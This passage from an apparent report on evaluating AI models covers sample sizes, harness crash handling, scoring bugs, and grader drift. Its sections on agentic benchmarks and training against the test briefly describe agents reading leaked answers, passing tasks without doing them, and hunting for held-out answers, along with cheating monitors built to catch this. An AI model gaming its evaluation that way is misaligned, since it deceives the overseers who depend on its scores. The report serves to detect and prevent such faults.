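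n = [(1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357) / 0.05]² ≈ 252.2,

which rounds up to 253 items. The team raises an alarm if measured accuracy is below about 86.9%, meaning that the model reads at most 219 of the 253 totals correctly.

If the team applied this rule separately to 20 countries where nothing had changed, it would have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction gives each country a false-alarm rate of 5%/20 = 0.25%, for which z_α = 2.807. Each country then needs 523 items, or 10,460 in total.

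| What the team wants to detect | Items needed |
|---|---|
| A fall from 90% to 85%, 5% false alarms | 253 |
| The same fall, 1% false alarms | 399 |
| The same fall in any of 20 slices, 5% false alarms overall | 523 per slice |
| The same fall, when the old accuracy is also an estimate from a separate test | 540 in each test |
| A fall from 90% to 88%, 5% false alarms | 1,471 |

The formula assumes that the items are independent. Ten invoices from one supplier share a layout, so the model tends to get them all right or all wrong. If items come in groups of m with a correlation of ρ within each group, the team needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many items. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, and the required number rises from 253 to about 710.

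Some countries will not have enough invoices. With only 100 invoices and a 0.25% false-alarm rate, the test has an 80% chance of raising an alarm only if accuracy falls to about 78%. The company can collect invoices for longer or combine similar countries. If it does neither, it should record that the test will probably miss smaller falls in those countries.

### Thresholds, release rules and responsibility

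A country with little data passes an alarm rule almost automatically. With 30 invoices and a 0.25% false-alarm rate, a model that is 85% accurate would raise the alarm less than 10% of the time.

A release rule can instead require evidence that the model is accurate enough, as the Suitability Filter does. The company could release the model in a country only if the test rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the model's accuracy there is 85% or lower. If the sample is too small to reject that hypothesis, the model isn't released. This is safer, but approving a good model takes more data. If the true accuracy is 90% in all 20 countries, the company needs about 650 invoices per country for an 80% chance that every country passes.

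The team should fix these rules before it sees any results, because a developer who picks the threshold afterwards can set it just below the model's score. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and draft the report of results before they start working with the model.

The guidance also recommends adjusting prompts and settings on items that are kept out of the final test. As a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the items go to tuning and 20–30% to the final test. With a benchmark of 1,000 items, the final test would have only 200 to 300, about enough for one overall score but far too few for separate scores on 20 slices. The guidance adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages, so a team can first decide how many items the final test needs and use the rest for tuning.

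Somebody must also have the authority to act. OpenAI's expert testers felt the GPT-4o update was slightly off, but the company had no rule that treated their unease as grounds to stop. El Filali and Bedar argue that evaluation results should directly determine whether to deploy a system, withdraw it or refer the decision upwards, and that engineers should not be solely responsible for them. The invoice company could name one manager who must switch a country to manual entry within a day of an alarm, and require anyone who overrules that manager to explain why in writing.

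The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. Bajaj proposes a separate "failure budget", or acceptable failure rate, for each of four kinds of use: critical decisions, customer service, internal work and experiments. A model that suggests totals to a clerk can therefore have a lower threshold than one that pays invoices automatically.

### Crashed items and missing scores

Inputs that confuse a model may also crash the software around it, so a shift can remove from the evaluation the items that would have revealed it. Suppose the company tests 1,000 invoices, 900 short and 100 long. The model reads 810 of the short ones correctly. Of the long ones, 80 crash the program, and the model reads 10 of the other 20 correctly.

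- If the harness skips crashed items, accuracy is 820/920 = 89.1%, and no alarm goes off.
- If the harness counts them as wrong, accuracy is 820/1,000 = 82.0%, and the alarm goes off.

The right figure depends on the cause. If long invoices will also crash the program when it is in use, they count as failures. If the test computer lost its network connection, the team should run those items again. Until the team knows the cause, it can report that accuracy on the full set is between 82% and 90%, where 90% assumes the model would have read all 80 correctly.

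Inspect, a widely used harness from the UK AI Security Institute, makes these choices explicit. The table combines the rules in UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* and *Handling Errors*.

| What happens on an item | What Inspect does |
|---|---|
| The model gives a wrong answer or uses the wrong format | Counts the item as wrong |
| The program crashes | Stops the whole run, unless the user has allowed errors |
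| The program crashes and the user has allowed errors | Leaves the item out of the score |
| The model's run crashes and the user has chosen to score such items | Scores whatever the model had produced |
| A grading model gives an unreadable verdict | Leaves the item out and counts it as unscored |

Suppose a run produces one right answer, one wrong answer, one crash and one unreadable verdict. If the run continues after the crash, Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2. If the crash happened while the model was working and the user scores the unfinished attempt as wrong, the accuracy is 1/3.

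Stopping at the first error is a sensible default for a release test, because nobody can overlook a run that produced no score. This is inconvenient for long runs, so users can set a tolerance for errors instead. One of the documentation's examples allows errors on up to 10% of items. That would be too high for the invoice company, because missing items could hide a fall twice as large as the one it wants to detect.

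Retrying crashed items can also inflate a score. If an agent completes a task in 50% of attempts, gives a wrong result in 10% and crashes in 40%, a harness that retries after each crash until the agent finishes will measure a success rate of 50/60 = 83%. UK AISI warns of this effect and advises users to check whether retried items have significantly different results from the rest.

A report of missing data can be incomplete. If Inspect runs an item twice and gets one correct answer and one unreadable verdict, its default method gives the item full marks and counts nothing as unscored. The log keeps the original verdicts, so a careful team would count missing attempts as well as missing items.

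### Scoring code that misreads answers

A harness can also mark correct answers wrong. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how this happened on a popular public ranking of language models. One test had 1,324 difficult maths problems, and models had to end each solution with a set sentence containing the answer. Many models put the answer in a box or in a sentence of their own, which the scoring code could not parse. The code also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different answers.

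Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models with a better parser, the part of the code that extracts and interprets answers. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems. Scores almost tripled for DeepSeek models and more than doubled for Qwen models, so the old ranking had partly measured how models formatted their answers. Staff found the problem because the Qwen models' scores were far below those their developer had reported.

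If a product needs answers in an exact format, a wrongly formatted answer is a real fault, but the team should count it separately from errors in the maths. The team should also check any new parser. Hugging Face's table of repaired examples gives the new parser's reading of the answer 41 as 4, which is either a misprint or another parsing fault.

The leaderboard had had scoring problems before. In *About GSM8K Scores*, Weyaxi asked why some models' results on that maths test were suddenly rising. A maintainer replied that a bug had made the scores of about 150 models much too low.

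Faults that raise scores are more dangerous, because they can prevent an alarm. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, studied 57 open-source harnesses and classified 16,560 problem reports from their public issue trackers. In about 8% of the reports, the code ran normally but computed the wrong result. Their examples include:

- A measure of word overlap between summaries came out near its maximum of 1.0 for a small Llama model on every summarisation task in one benchmark, until a user compared the scores with published ones.
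- A test of social bias assumed that "unknown" answers always had the same positions in a list, and misclassified more than 8,000 answers when somebody ran it on differently arranged data.

Another fault affected a common measure for models that outline objects in images. Let TP be the number of pixels the model correctly marks as part of the object, FP the number it wrongly marks and FN the number it misses. The code should have computed

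intersection over union = TP / (TP + FP + FN),

but it left out FP, which gives recall, TP / (TP + FN). If an object covers 100 of an image's 1,000 pixels and the model marks the whole image, the correct score is 100/1,000 = 0.1. The faulty code would give 100/100 = 1.0.

A mismatch between two pieces of software can also make a score wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a trivia test when one program ran it and 0.070 when another did, because the two programs processed text in incompatible ways.

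The 8% figure does not measure how often harness scores are wrong, because popular projects attract more reports, a trivial complaint counts as much as a serious one, and a silent fault is counted only after someone notices it.

### Grading models used on unfamiliar outputs

When an answer can take many forms, a team often has a language model grade it. That grader can suffer from distribution shift itself. Suppose it approves 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones on the outputs used to check it. If the tested model's true accuracy is 90%, the measured accuracy is

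0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%.

A new version of the model is right only 80% of the time but writes longer, more confident answers, and the grader approves half of its wrong ones. The measured accuracy is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 86%,

so a ten-point fall leaves the score unchanged.

To catch this, people need to grade a random sample of the new outputs. In this example, the automatic grader would disagree with a perfect human grader on 5% of the old version's answers and 14% of the new version's. The International Network recommends comparing automatic grades with human judgments on a representative sample. It also suggests using several graders, or correcting the scores with prediction-powered inference, which Zhang, Cai and colleagues used to reduce the number of labels a monitor needs. Checking last year's outputs is not enough if the model, the language or the length of the answers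 has changed since.

### Tasks that a do-nothing agent passes

An agent that fails completely should score zero, but some benchmarks reward an agent for doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested this on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent using GPT-4o passed 35%, so a shift that stopped the GPT-4o agent from responding would have raised its score.

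Zhu and colleagues drew on such problems to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It separately checks whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the intended skill, and whether a passing score means that it completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had faults on the first point, seven had faults on the second, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a test of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing a single job. KernelBench, which tests low-level code for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them.

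These benchmarks were chosen partly for their popularity, so the counts do not describe benchmarks in general. They do show that even widely used benchmarks need checking.

### Known answers and deliberately broken models

A team can find many of these faults before testing a real model by running the harness on inputs whose correct scores the team already knows.

| Input | Correct result | Fault it can expose |
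|---|---|---|
| The reference answers, written in every acceptable format | 100% | A parser that cannot read correct answers |
| Empty answers | 0%, except where doing nothing is right | Tasks that a do-nothing agent passes |
| The same answer to every item | The share of items with that answer | A metric that rewards marking everything |
| Correct answers attached to the wrong items | About the score from guessing | Scoring code that ignores the question |
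| A real model's answers, with one correct answer in 18 replaced by a wrong one | A fall from 90% to 85% | A threshold or alert that does not work |

The formats in the first row matter because a total may appear as 1.234,50 on a German invoice and 1,234.50 on an American one. A parser that passes on American answers could misread every German one. For tasks with many steps, Zhu and colleagues recommend an automatic solver that carries out a known correct solution, which also proves the task is possible.

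The last row tests the whole chain, including the person who should receive the alert. With 253 items, a measured score that drops to exactly 85% is below the 86.9% threshold, so the alarm must go off. If it doesn't, the harness or the alert is faulty.

Tests with known answers cannot reveal every fault, because somebody has to think of each test. Zhao and colleagues suggest two other methods. Differential testing runs two independent implementations of a metric on the same outputs, which would have exposed the missing FP. Metamorphic testing checks that scores follow a rule that must hold even when nobody knows the right score. For example, replacing a summary with a perfect one must never lower the similarity to the reference.

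Zhu and colleagues also advise looking for odd patterns in small trial runs. If agents fail only the easy tasks, those tasks may be broken, and if they pass only the hard ones, they may have found a shortcut. Comparing a few results with published scores can also reveal a badly configured model, although the published scores may be wrong.

### False alarms and alarm fatigue

Even a correct harness will raise false alarms, and staff who see too many may start to ignore them, as with hospital sepsis alerts. Suppose accuracy has really fallen to 85% in one test out of 20. With 253 items, the share of alarms that are correct is

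(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 46%.

More than half of the alarms are false. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% while keeping the power at 80% takes 399 invoices and raises the share of correct alarms to 81%. For this company, using 146 more invoices is probably better than having a team that no longer trusts the alarm.

Another option is to repeat the test on 253 new items after each alarm and act only if the second test also raises an alarm. This cuts false alarms to one in 400 tests and needs extra items only occasionally, but it detects a real fall only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). It suits cases where staff can easily correct a mistake later. Where a missed failure could injure someone, the team should act on the first alarm and investigate afterwards.

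### When teams train against the test

A test loses value each time a team uses it to improve the model. Suppose developers build 20 versions of the invoice reader, each with a true accuracy of 85%, and submit the one that scores highest on the same 253 items. If the versions make independent errors, the highest score will average about 89%. That is well above the alarm threshold, although no version meets the requirement.

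Developers can cause the same problem on purpose by training on the kinds of change that the test uses. The robot policy trained on altered scenes, for example, improved on one altered benchmark but not on another. The invoice team should therefore keep a final set of items that the developers never see, limit how often anyone uses it, and leave at least one kind of change out of training.

Held-out data is harder to protect when evaluating agents, because they may look for the answers themselves. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to improve published machine-learning methods, keeps them away from the held-out data. A separate agent computes the scores with standard code, and another looks for cheating. The researchers checked the cheating judgments against human ones, and they added protections after pilot runs revealed shortcuts.

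NIST, the US standards agency, has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme begins with models that handle both images and text. Because developers can't see the test data, they can't train on it directly. They could still learn from repeated submissions which changes raise the score, so the test items need replacing from time to time.

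### Testing after release

Once the model is in use, the company needs two kinds of test. The first uses a fixed set of items and can detect changes in the model or the software, such as an update that an outside supplier did not announce. An unchanged model will keep getting about the same score on those items even if the incoming invoices change, so the second test uses new invoices for which the company has the correct totals.

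If staff check 60 random invoices a week, they will have enough to detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85% after just over four weeks. A drop to 50% would be obvious in the first week. Two-sample tests on the incoming scans can detect a change sooner, but staff still need the correct totals to find out whether it affects accuracy.

Most harnesses offer little help with this stage. Zhao and colleagues found that only five of the 57 could alert users when a score dropped between runs, and only four could sample inputs from real use. Just 13 reported the uncertainty of a score, so teams using the others have to calculate it themselves to tell a real drop from noise.

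### What official guidance covers

Official guidance now covers much of this work, but organisations still largely decide for themselves what to do about a bad score. In January 2026, NIST released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance that it introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers how to define objectives, choose benchmarks, run the evaluation, and analyse and report the results, including advice on debugging and statistical uncertainty.

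*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers, argues that the draft gives too little weight to reliability. The researchers ran 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish an agent that always solves the same 70 of 100 tasks from one that has a 70% chance of solving each task. Over five runs, the first agent solves 70 tasks every time, while the second would solve only about 17 all five times on average (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168). The researchers want evaluators to repeat each task, vary the wording and conditions, and report the worst outcomes as well as the average.

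The International Network's guidance, published in July 2026, builds on the NIST draft. It covers power calculations, small trial runs, full logs and worst-case statistics for risk assessments. It applies to existing benchmarks and doesn't cover how to design new ones or interpret results. A team following it would probably avoid many harness faults but still have to write its own stress tests and release rules.

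Later NIST documents fill some of the gaps. AI 800-3 recommends statistical models that often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods, and illustrates them with results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft framework for fields whose requirements and test methods differ widely.

According to El Filali and Bedar, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models covered by its Article 55 to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but gives little detail on what those methods are. This flexibility lets the rules keep up with new techniques, but a company could run a respectable evaluation without ever deciding which score would stop a release.
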